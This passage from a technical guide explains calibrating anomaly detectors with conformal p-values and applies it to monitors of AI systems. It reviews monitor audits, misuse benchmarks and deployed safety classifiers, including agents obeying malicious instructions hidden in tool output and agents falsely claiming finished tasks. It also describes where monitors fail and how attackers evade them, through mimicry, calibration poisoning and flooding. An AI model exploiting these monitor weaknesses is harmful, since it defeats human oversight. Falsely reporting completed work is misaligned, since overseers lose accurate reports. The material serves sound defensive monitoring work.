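Downward drift is harder to notice. If the scores fell by half a standard deviation, the team would get about 12 false alarms a day instead of 100 and could mistake the drop for an improvement. Anomalies whose scores fell by the same amount would be less likely to reach the threshold.

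The simplest repair is to recalibrate on recent benign samples. Krönert and colleagues note that after an abrupt change in a time series, the old detector classifies every point as anomalous, so an operator has to rebuild both the training and calibration sets. If benign scores have the same distribution before and after the change, the operator can keep older samples for calibration, which shortens the wait. The service in the running example receives 100,000 sessions in less than two and a half hours, but sessions from one morning may not represent nights and weekends, so a random sample from a whole week is safer.

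### Weighting the calibration samples

A team that can't collect enough recent data can reweight the data it has. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give the example of a reference panel of normal transactions that includes extra female users to balance the sexes. The panel then no longer matches live traffic. To correct for this, each sample gets a weight w, which is how many times more common that kind of benign sample is in live traffic than in the calibration set. The p-value becomes

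p = (w_new + total weight of calibration samples with scores ≥ new score) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration samples)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula.

Suppose 20% of 100,000 calibration sessions came from phones, but phones now account for half of the benign traffic. Phone sessions get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and all others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If ten calibration sessions score above a new phone session, eight of them from phones, their total weight is 8 × 2.5 + 2 × 0.625 = 21.25. Adding the new session's own weight of 2.5 gives a p-value of about 24 in 100,000, compared with 11 in 100,000 without weighting. At a cut-off of 1 in 5,000, the session would raise an alarm only without the weights.

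Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) measures this with Kish's effective sample size:

N_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

In the phone example, the effective size is 64,000. If only 1% of the calibration sessions had come from phones, each phone session would have a weight of 50, and the effective size would be about 4,000. Even a phone session that outscored the entire calibration set would get a p-value of about 1 in 2,000, so no phone session could raise an alarm at a cut-off of 1 in 10,000.

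A team knows the weights if it chose the sampling rates itself. Otherwise it has to estimate them, often by training a classifier to distinguish calibration samples from live ones. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of both and gives a sample a 75% probability of being live, the sample's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Araz and Spannowsky estimated weights in this way for the particle collisions described earlier. The drift that caused their excess false alarms was small, with an average background score of 0.283 in the calibration region and 0.292 in the region they searched. Weighting corrected the FPR but raised the minimum p-value.

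Weighting also made true anomalies harder to detect. It raised the anomalies' median p-value from 0.049 to 0.087 when 1% of the collisions in the searched region came from the new particle, and from 0.048 to 0.105 when 5% did. The classifier's only input was the anomaly score, so its weights corrected for any increase in high scores, whether from drift or from real anomalies. Because this error raises p-values, it does not add false alarms, and the FPR stayed at or below 5% even when 20% of the collisions were anomalies.

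Weights are harder to estimate for very low cut-offs because fewer calibration samples lie above the threshold. At a 5% cut-off, about 19,000 of the physicists' 380,000 calibration samples lay above it. With 100,000 sessions and a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, only about ten do.

Weighting can't correct every kind of drift. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that the calibration set must contain some samples of every kind that occurs in live traffic. If it has no Swahili conversations, weighting can't be used to estimate how they normally score. Weighting by device type also works only if phone sessions still score as they did during calibration. If a redesigned app changes their scores, the team needs new phone sessions for calibration.

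Weighted p-values still limit the expected number of false alarms at a fixed cut-off. But the usual proof that BH controls the FDR no longer applies, because Jin and Candès showed that weighting can destroy the positive dependence it requires. They propose weighted conformalized selection instead. For each test sample, this procedure recomputes the p-values of all the others as if that sample belonged to the calibration set, then uses BH to find a cut-off for it. A final step prunes the list of alarms. The procedure controls the FDR, but it would need a million runs of BH for one day of the running example. In simulations with 1,000 calibration samples and 1,000 test samples, plain BH on weighted p-values also kept the FDR below its target, though there is no proof that it always does.

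### Anomalies in the calibration set

Undetected anomalies in the calibration set usually make alarms rarer. Suppose one of 100,000 calibration sessions is an extreme anomaly. A new session that scores higher than every calibration session except that one gets a p-value of 2/100,001 instead of 1/100,001. Because the p-value doubles, the minimum number of alarms at which BH can include the session also doubles.

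At a fixed cut-off α, the damage from anomalies in the calibration data depends on how their share compares with α. If α is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the tenth-highest of the 100,000 calibration scores. One extreme anomaly among them moves the threshold to the ninth-highest benign score, which reduces the expected number of false alarms from 100 a day to 90 and probably causes few missed detections. Ten extreme anomalies move the threshold above every benign score, and a new anomaly then raises an alarm only if it scores higher than the least extreme of the ten.

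Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a general version of this result. For a calibration set with n₀ benign samples and n₁ anomalies, the FPR is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of the calibration anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. A good detector has a small F, which makes the limit lower than α. If the detector is so poor that F = 1, the limit is slightly higher than α. For example, with a cut-off of 1% and 5% anomalies in the calibration set, it is about 1.05%.

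They also tested three ways of handling contaminated data on six image collections. The benign samples were everyday photographs, and the anomalies came from other sources, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The table gives the average FPR for a target of 1%.

| Anomalies in the calibration set | No cleaning | Remove the highest scores unchecked | Check the 50 highest scores and remove only anomalies |
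|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Without cleaning, the detector raised fewer false alarms than the target allowed, but it also missed anomalies. With a perfectly clean calibration set, it would have detected 17%, 55% and 96% more of them at the three levels of contamination. Checking the 50 highest-scoring samples recovered most of this loss, with gains of 17%, 52% and 79%. When the 50 checks were used on randomly chosen samples and the detector was calibrated on those alone, it never raised an alarm, because no p-value can be below 1/51 with at most 50 calibration samples.

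The proof for the checking method covers at most α(n + 1) checks, which is only ten for 100,000 sessions and a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. Bashari and colleagues made more checks than this on the Shuttle data, and the method still stayed within its target. This supports the earlier suggestion to review the few hundred highest-scoring calibration sessions.

### A calibration set without its upper tail

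Removing the highest scores without checking them raised the FPR because some of them belonged to benign samples. If a share τ of benign samples is missing from the top of the calibration set, a cut-off of α produces an FPR of

τ + α(1 − τ)

With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, removing the top 0.1% of benign calibration scores raises the FPR to 11 in 10,000, or about 1,100 false alarms a day. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) explains that the guarantee then holds only for new samples that follow the distribution left after trimming, which is not the distribution of live traffic.

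In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) accept this error in a system that detects unusual road traffic. They remove the top 2% of calibration scores, assume that at most 2% of the calibration set is anomalous, and prove that the FPR is at most α + 0.04, where α is the cut-off. This limit is 9% at a cut-off of 5%, but at a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 it would be about 400 times the cut-off.

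A team can make the same mistake without deliberately trimming the data. Sessions that raised no alarm are a convenient source of "normal" data, but they leave out every benign session that scored above the old threshold. Suppose the team recalibrates the same detector on such sessions each month, always with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. The first recalibration lowers the threshold and raises the FPR to about 2 in 10,000. The next calibration set therefore leaves out more benign sessions, and the second recalibration raises the FPR to about 3 in 10,000. After a year, the team would get about 1,300 false alarms a day instead of 100. If the old alarms came from a different detector, the error would depend on how many of the same benign sessions both detectors score as unusual.

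Jin and Candès describe similar selection in college admissions. A college that wants to predict which applicants will graduate has outcomes only for the students it chose under its earlier admission criteria.

The best fix is to draw calibration sessions at random from all traffic, before any detector filters it, and then check the highest scores for anomalies. A team that has only filtered records can add back the benign sessions that reviewers found among the alarms. If reviewers opened a random fifth of the alarms, each benign session they found should get a weight of 5. Calibrating only on reviewed sessions would cause the opposite error. Most of them have high scores, so the threshold would be far too high and the detector would miss many anomalies.

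### Many samples from one user

As explained earlier, similar sessions from the same user make the FPR less predictable, because the calibration set contains less information than its size suggests. Sessions that a script generates from one template have the same effect. If each user contributes c sessions, and ρ is the correlation between two sessions of the same user in whether they exceed the threshold, the effective calibration size is

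n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

For 100,000 sessions with 20 from each user, the effective sample size is 5,000 if ρ = 1 and about 20,800 if ρ = 0.2. Statisticians call the ratio of actual to effective sample size the design effect, and Araz and Spannowsky use it for p-values that share a calibration set.

Correlation can also raise the average FPR at very low cut-offs. Suppose each of 5,000 users contributes 20 identical sessions to the calibration set, and a benign session then arrives from a new user. That session has a 1 in 5,001 chance of outscoring the whole calibration set, but if it does, its p-value is 1/100,001.

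| Cut-off α | Actual FPR for new users |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |

Real sessions are less alike than this, so the error is usually smaller. To avoid it, the team can keep one random session from each user. The smallest possible p-value is then 1 in 5,001, and to lower it the team needs more users, not more sessions from the same ones. Keeping one session per user underrepresents heavy users. If their sessions tend to score differently, the team should weight each kept session by the number of sessions its user contributed.

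Correlation between live sessions doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in clusters. If an average of 100 false alarms a day came in groups of 20, the daily number would have a standard deviation of about 45 instead of 10.

Samples that are close together in time can also be correlated. Chandra and colleagues leave a six-hour gap between their calibration and test periods to reduce this correlation. A longer gap weakens it further but gives the traffic more time to drift.

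### Groups with different false-positive rates

A low overall FPR can hide a much higher one in a small group. Suppose the overall FPR is 1 in 10,000, and users of screen readers (software that reads web pages aloud) account for 2% of benign sessions but half of the false alarms. Their FPR is then 25 in 10,000, about 50 times everyone else's.

Araz and Spannowsky simulated six groups whose benign scores rose from one group to the next and calibrated them together. The p-values looked valid overall, but the average within each group, which should have been 0.5, ranged from 0.66 in the lowest-scoring group to 0.33 in the highest.

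Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, ranks a new sample only against the n_g calibration samples from its own group:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores in the group ≥ new score) / (n_g + 1)

The proof of validity then applies within each group, so every group has an FPR of at most α. In the simulation, this brought the average p-value back to 0.5 in all six groups. The team has to define the groups before it looks at the scores. If it defines a group to isolate a cluster of high scores, the guarantee no longer holds.

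*Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) applies the method to photons in a particle detector, using about 6,000 calibration photons in each of five energy groups. At a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the false-positive rate averaged 0.90 in 1,000 over repeated random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in 1,000, which is about as much variation as chance would produce in samples of this size. A threshold based on an assumed score distribution flagged six times as many photons as it should have.

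Ranking each group separately requires more calibration data. A random set of 100,000 sessions contains about 2,000 from screen-reader users, so the smallest p-value in that group is about 1 in 2,000. At a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, no session in the group could raise an alarm, and an attacker could avoid detection by using a screen reader. The group needs 9,999 calibration sessions, which would take a random sample of about 500,000. The team could collect fewer sessions overall by adding extra ones from this group only. This requires no weights, because the team ranks each group separately.

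If that is also impractical, the team can adjust the scores, for example by subtracting each group's average score in the training data, and then calibrate all the groups together. The overall guarantee still holds, but the groups' FPRs will be only roughly equal.

### Checking validity on live traffic

If the p-values are valid and ties are rare, benign samples have p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. When anomalies are rare, nearly all live samples are benign, so an operator can check this without labels by counting the p-values at or below several cut-offs. The table shows the counts for a million independent sessions and a calibration set of 99,999. The third column combines daily variation with calibration error, and the last column assumes normally distributed scores.

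| Cut-off | Expected count | Standard deviation from chance | Expected count if scores drift up by 0.05 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 330 | 11,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 105 | 1,180 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 33 | 122 |

Such a small drift is clear only in the first row. But if a new automated tool produced 100 benign sessions a day with extreme scores, the count in the first row would rise by only 1%, while the count in the last row would double. The operator should therefore check both high and low cut-offs, and repeat the counts for each large group, because errors in different groups can cancel out. A large attack would also produce too many small p-values, so reviewers can examine a random sample of the alarms to tell it apart from drift.

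An operator who checks the counts every day will eventually see an unusual one by chance. Conformal martingales are designed for continuous checking. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe one that starts at 1 and is multiplied by

εp^(ε − 1)

for each new p-value, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the stream runs. A total that high is therefore good evidence that the traffic has changed. This limit doesn't automatically apply to p-values from one fixed calibration set, because they depend on each other. It does apply if the operator ranks each new sample among all the earlier ones and breaks ties at random.

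### Adversaries

These checks can't show whether the detector still catches anomalies, because the guarantee covers only benign samples. An attacker who learns to imitate ordinary sessions can reduce the detection rate to almost zero while the FPR stays at α. The team can detect some losses by regularly running known anomalies through the detector, but this reveals little about new kinds of attack.

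An attacker can also tamper with the calibration set. As calculated above, ten extremely unusual sessions among 100,000 are enough to raise the threshold for a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 above every benign score. This would make false alarms rarer, so the guarantee would still hold.

The attacker could also send thousands of harmless but very strange sessions. These don't come from the benign distribution, so the alarms they raise don't count as false. The FPR would stay within its limit while the team spent all 200 daily reviews on them.

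## Monitors of AI systems: the unit of an alarm and results at low false-alarm rates

A monitor of an AI system is a detector that watches an LLM or an agent (an LLM that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser) and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. In the running example, each session gets one score when it ends. Many monitors instead produce scores throughout a session, for example one for every token (a word or piece of a word), message or action. The FPR of such a monitor depends on what counts as one sample.

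The sample should be whatever a single alarm causes to be reviewed or interrupted. If a reviewer reads the whole session after an alarm, the sample is the session, no matter how many of its tokens scored high. If an alarm stops a single answer, the sample is the exchange (one prompt and its answer). If an alarm closes an account, the sample is everything that user has done.

### How small error rates add up

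Suppose a benign session gives the monitor r chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p, and the chances are independent. The session avoids a false alarm only if all r chances pass quietly, which has probability (1 − p)^r, so

P(at least one alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^r

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this to an FPR of 5% per row, where a row is one scored item in a dataset. A benign task with ten rows has a 40.1% chance of a false alarm, and one with 20 rows has a 64.2% chance. An FPR of 1 in 10,000 per token gives a session of 2,000 tokens an 18% chance of a false alarm. If every benign session in the running example were that long, about 181,000 would raise a false alarm each day.

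Real scores aren't independent, since neighbouring tokens tend to score alike. Without assuming independence, Gao shows only that the chance of an alarm during the whole task lies between p and rp. For ten rows at 5% each, that chance is 5% if the rows always raise alarms together and 50% if no two ever do. Testing on more rows doesn't narrow this range, because it only gives a more precise estimate of p.

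For a session of 2,000 tokens, the Bonferroni correction achieves an FPR of 1 in 10,000 per session by setting the cut-off for each token at 1 in 20 million. This is far too strict if high scores come in runs.

### Calibrating on the highest score

It is better to score each session by its highest token score and rank that score among those of the benign calibration sessions. The conformal guarantee then applies to whole sessions, however the tokens within a session depend on each other. The calibration size n is the number of sessions, so 100,000 benign sessions of 2,000 tokens each give n = 100,000 rather than 200 million.

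The monitor can raise the alarm as soon as a token's score passes the threshold, without waiting for the session to end. The session's highest score has then passed the threshold too, so the FPR per session stays the same.

Gao notes that Schirmer and colleagues already used this kind of rule in 2026, flagging an LLM output if any step crosses a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal risk control, which limits an average loss. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, this gives the same rule as conformal p-values.

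Using the highest score in a session makes false alarms more likely in long sessions, which have more chances to cross the threshold. At low rates, and with roughly independent tokens, a session ten times as long has about ten times the FPR. The overall FPR stays at its calibrated level if live sessions are as long as the calibration sessions, but it rises if users start to give an agent longer tasks.

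Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones as well, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three ways of combining the token scores.

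| Score for the whole prompt | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest token score, summed over 20 scoring functions | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% |

Taking the mean score over a long prompt hides a short attack. The highest score finds every attack but also flags most harmless prompts, because among 900,000 tokens a few nearly always score high by chance. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the highest score removes most of these isolated peaks, and the researchers selected this third probe for further experiments. A team that preferred the highest score could calibrate it separately on long benign prompts to lower its false-alarm rate from 82.1% to a chosen level, but the higher threshold might miss some attacks.

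### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on monitors usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen benign sample, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. Johnston and colleagues used this measure for their detectors of faulty answers.

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the FPR at every possible threshold. Only FPRs below 1 in 10,000 matter to the team in the running example, and they take up a ten-thousandth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most 0.0001 to the area.

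Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different numbers of anomalies at a low FPR. Suppose that with monitor A, 80% of anomalies outscore every benign sample and the other 20% score just like benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. With monitor B, every anomaly outscores exactly 90% of benign samples, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At an FPR of 1 in 10,000, monitor A catches 8 of the day's 10 anomalies and monitor B catches none.

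Most monitors lie between these extremes. If benign and anomalous scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detects 63% of anomalies at an FPR of 5%, but only 4% at an FPR of 1 in 10,000.

Comparing monitors at the same flag rate, the share of all samples that raise an alarm, is closer to what reviewers experience. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. At the same flag rate, simple classifiers based on word or action counts found four to eight times as many false claims as the best LLM asked to judge the agent's work.

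### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao tested how well monitors with a good AUROC work once someone has to fix a threshold. The audit covers four tasks:

- Models Under Pressure: recognise prompts about high-stakes situations.
- Refusal prediction: predict whether the LLM Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.
- AgentDojo: predict whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output.
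- ST-WebAgentBench: predict whether an agent that works in a web browser will fail at its task.

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that reads text, one that reads activations, and a joint monitor that combines them. Gao set each threshold by applying the single-threshold certificate described earlier to the highest score within each benign unit, so with 95% confidence, at most 5% (or 10%) of new benign units should exceed it. The table gives the FPR and detection rate on separate test data.

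| Task and monitor | Benign calibration units | AUROC | FPR, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | FPR, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusal prediction, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
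| ST-WebAgentBench, activations at the last token | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

On the first two tasks, the monitors stayed within their limits and detected most of their targets, though Gao had required a detection rate of 80% in advance. Activations clearly helped at the 5% limit. The joint monitor detected 64% of high-stakes prompts, compared with 38% for text alone, and 72% of refusals, compared with 61%. The small calibration set for Models Under Pressure probably lowered the detection rate. With 69 units, the 5% certificate requires the highest calibration score as the threshold, so the FPR averages only 1.4%.

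On AgentDojo, one unit is a case, which consists of ten attempts by the agent at the same task. A false alarm means that a safe attempt in the case scored above the threshold, and a detection means that an unsafe one did. Some cases contain both kinds. The monitor based on mean activations ranked single attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. To raise an alarm, an unsafe attempt had to outscore the highest-scoring safe attempt in 99 of the 100 calibration cases, which is much harder than outscoring one safe attempt picked at random. (With 38 independent cases, a true detection rate of up to about 8% could still produce no detections.)

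Gao also varied the number of attempts per case and recalibrated each time. At the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt each, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five, and 2 of 38 with ten. The counts are small and the mix of cases changed with the number of attempts, but a detection rate measured on single attempts doesn't carry over to a system that retries.

The AgentDojo thresholds for the 10% limit failed in the other direction, with too many false alarms. The last-token activation monitor in the table raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. The cause was therefore probably a difference between the two sets, which involved different user tasks, rather than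 bad luck with the calibration set. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat tool Slack, where its FPR was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign units, too few to certify a false-positive rate (FPR) limit of 10%, which requires 29 at 95% confidence, or 5%, which requires 59. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao recorded this as an abstention instead of an FPR of zero. The shortage is easy to overlook because the test set alone contained 2,237 scored actions. Those actions came from only 173 runs, and the runs came from even fewer task templates.

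A high AUROC can be the wrong goal when training a monitor. In an exploratory test on refusal prediction, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only at FPRs of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

Gao presents the four tasks as case studies, not as a sample of all monitors, and the AgentDojo test had two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The limits are also loose, since a limit of 5% is 500 times the running example's cut-off of 1 in 10,000. Certifying that cut-off at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 benign units, 80 times as many as in Gao's largest calibration set.

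### When benign samples share the top score

Many monitors are LLMs that read a session and rate how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. If 5% of benign sessions get a 10, no threshold can produce an FPR between zero and 5%, because the monitor either flags every session rated 10 or flags nothing.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Most of the monitors averaged five ratings for each message and used the highest average as the transcript's score. One monitor read the whole conversation so far and rated the intent behind it. It caught 96% of users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, at a false-positive rate (FPR) of at most 10%. But on transcripts with malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, the lowest FPR it could reach was 63%. For another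 monitor, the minimum was 86%.

Conformal p-values don't remove this floor. A session with the top score ties with 63% of the calibration set, so its p-value is at least 0.63, no matter how many benign samples the team collects. Breaking ties at random would allow any FPR, but at a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, an anomaly with the top score would raise an alarm only about 1.6 times in 10,000 (0.0001/0.63).

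The floor depends on the benign samples as well as on the monitor. In this part of the benchmark, the benign transcripts also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent reads and refuses, so a monitor that rates the whole conversation finds something suspicious in them as well as in the attacks. When the researchers asked the same model to rate only the agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of the attacks at an FPR of at most 10%. Few sessions in ordinary traffic contain hidden instructions, so the whole-conversation monitor's floor would probably be much lower there.

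Before calibrating, a team can check for ties by counting how many benign samples get the top score. For a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, no more than about 1 in 10,000 benign samples can get that score. If more do, the team needs a finer score, such as the probability that some safety classifiers assign to the word "unsafe". The team can also break ties with a second score, as long as it chooses that score before looking at the calibration data.

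Pramod and colleagues also recorded when each monitor raised its first alarm. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than when the agent carried out the user's overall goal. On the split-up tasks, the monitor that caught 96% of harmful transcripts could be timely in at most 17% of them under the same limit on false alarms. Most of its other alarms came too early. This may not matter to a reviewer who reads the whole session afterwards, but an automatic block would have stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong.

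### Rates from deployed monitors

Companies that run monitors on live traffic mostly publish flag rates, because they don't know which samples are benign. If f is the flag rate, and π, D and F are the prevalence, detection rate and FPR as before, then

f = πD + (1 − π)F

The FPR is therefore at most f/(1 − π), which is nearly f when anomalies are rare. Precision is πD/f, so it is at most π/f. A flag rate limits the FPR, but it gives no information about precision unless the prevalence is known.

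Anthropic has published figures for its constitutional classifiers, which block attempts to get dangerous help from its Claude models, for example with chemical weapons. The first appeared in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and a later one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's figures for the monitor of its own coding agents. The table compares these figures with those for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected.

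| Monitor | Rate | What the rate measures | What an alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.38% of conversations | Increase in refusals in a random sample | Blocks the answer |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 0.05% of queries | Flag rate on live traffic | Blocks the answer in normal use |
| Google DeepMind | 0.7% of short prompts, 1.23% of long ones | FPR on prompts assumed to be benign | Can trigger a safeguard in place of a normal answer |
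| OpenAI | Between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 agent runs | Flag rate, including deliberate tests | Goes to staff for review |

Anthropic's first figure is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The second comes from a month in which the new system scored live traffic without acting on it, and it includes every flagged query, harmful or not. If the system flagged 0.05% of the sessions in the running example, it would raise 500 alarms a day, of which at most 10 could be true. Precision would be higher if Anthropic's traffic contains many more real attempts than that, which it may.

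The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement, because one figure counts conversations and the other counts queries. In a closer comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, their version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. The new system's main advantages are that it uses about a thirtieth of the computation and resists attack. Hired testers found only one serious way around it in about 198,000 attempts.

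In the same paper, the researchers set the thresholds of the older design and a newer one so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, which spared users some refusals, but calibrating on one source does not guarantee that the rate on another will stay below the target.

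The formula for repeated chances applies again to a user who sends many queries. If 0.05% of benign queries were refused, independently of each other, a user who sent 1,000 benign queries would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

Google DeepMind's figures are true FPRs in that they come from prompts the researchers treated as benign, such as ordinary coding requests. The selected probe's FPR was 6.7% on harmless computer-security questions labelled by cybersecurity experts. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This keeps false alarms low but doesn't guarantee any particular limit. At an FPR of 0.7%, the probe would flag 7,000 of the million daily sessions, though it can also pass uncertain prompts to a larger model for a second check.

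OpenAI's monitor has the lowest rate of the four and is the only one in the table whose alarms go to people. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, about seven a day. None reached the highest level. OpenAI staff triggered many of the alerts by provoking misbehaviour to test the system, so the FPR must be lower than the flag rate. Two of the company's safety and security teams reviewed the alerts, and the share they confirmed as genuine would be the precision.

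OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported as a problem, along with others they had not reported. This is useful evidence that the monitor detects misbehaviour, but employees can only report what they notice, and misbehaviour that is hard for people to spot may also be hard for the monitor to detect.

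## The threshold a review team can afford

An alarm that goes to a person takes up part of that person's working day, so a team that knows how many cases it can review can work backwards to a threshold. Suppose N samples arrive each day, with prevalence π, detection rate D and FPR F as before. The average number of alarms is then N(πD + (1 − π)F). For this to stay within the review budget B, the FPR must satisfy

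F ≤ (B − πDN) / ((1 − π)N)

When anomalies are rare, the right-hand side is close to B/N. A conformal cut-off of α keeps the average FPR at or below α, so the highest cut-off the team can afford is about

α = B / N

In the running example, the ceiling is 200/1,000,000, or 2 in 10,000. Leaving room for 10 true alarms lowers it to 1.9 in 10,000. If the same team screened a billion sessions a day, the ceiling would be 2 in 10 million, and the team would need nearly five million calibration sessions before any conformal p-value could be that low. At that volume, there would be 10,000 alarms a day at a rate of one per 100,000 sessions, the low end of the flag rate reported for OpenAI's coding monitor.

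The cut-off B/N doesn't depend on the detector. A better detector catches more anomalies at that cut-off, but it doesn't allow the team to use a higher one. Axelsson's lone security officer faced the same limit with a much smaller B.

### From hours to cases

The budget itself comes from a division:

B = 60 × reviewer hours a day / minutes per case

Five people who each spend six hours a day on alarms have 30 hours in total, enough for 200 cases at nine minutes each. The time per case can vary a lot between workplaces. Erbacher's calculation allowed five minutes. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked five developers and code reviewers at the Chinese company Tencent about alarms from a program that scans code for bugs, who estimated that each round of review takes about 10 minutes. A second person checks any alarm the first reviewer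 dismisses, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes and a real bug only 10. At 20 minutes per case, the same 30 hours cover 90 cases, and the ceiling falls to 0.9 in 10,000. Estimates from five people are rough, but a team can easily time its own reviews.

The number of alarms also varies by chance. If it averages exactly 200 a day, it will exceed 200 on nearly half of all days. If the team carries the excess over to the next day, the backlog would average more than 100 cases after 100 days, because a team with no spare capacity never reliably catches up. To stay within 200 alarms on 95% of days, the team should aim for an average of at most about 178, assuming the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. For a daily budget B of about this size, B − 1.6√B is a good approximation of the target average.

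That margin assumes that false alarms are independent. If they came in groups of 20, as in the earlier example of correlated sessions, the team would need to aim for about 123 false alarms. Traffic also varies, so N should be the volume on a busy day.

### Three rules on the same traffic

Instead of using a fixed p-value cut-off, the team could review the 200 highest-scoring sessions each day, whatever their p-values, or run BH on all of the day's sessions with an FDR target of 10%.

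To compare these rules, suppose 5 of the day's 10 anomalies score above practically every benign session, 2 more rank in the top 150, 1 ranks between 201st and 1,000th, and 2 look ordinary. These ranks fit the detection rates used earlier, 50% at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and 80% at 1 in 1,000. The fixed cut-off is 1.7 in 10,000, and BH has the two million or more calibration sessions it needs. The table gives typical results for this day and two others.

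| | Fixed cut-off | 200 highest scores | BH at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 10 anomalies | 177 alarms, 7 true | 200 cases, 7 true | 5 or 6 alarms, 5 true |
| No anomalies | 170 alarms, none true | 200 cases, none true | No alarms on 90% of such days |
| Attack with 500 clear anomalies | 670 alarms, 500 true | 200 cases, nearly all true | About 556 alarms, 500 true |
| What the rule fixes | False-positive rate | Workload | Average share of false alarms |
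| What it leaves free | Workload and precision | Precision and the score needed for review | Workload and false-positive rate |

Reviewing the highest scores requires no calibration set, because the rule uses only the order of the day's scores. The list always contains 200 cases, so drift can't increase the reviewers' workload. But the team would no longer see the sudden increase in alarms that signals a change. As with BH, it would also have to wait until the end of the day to know which sessions to review.

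BH leaves most of the budget unused on an ordinary day, but on the day of the attack it produces almost three times as many alarms as the team can open.

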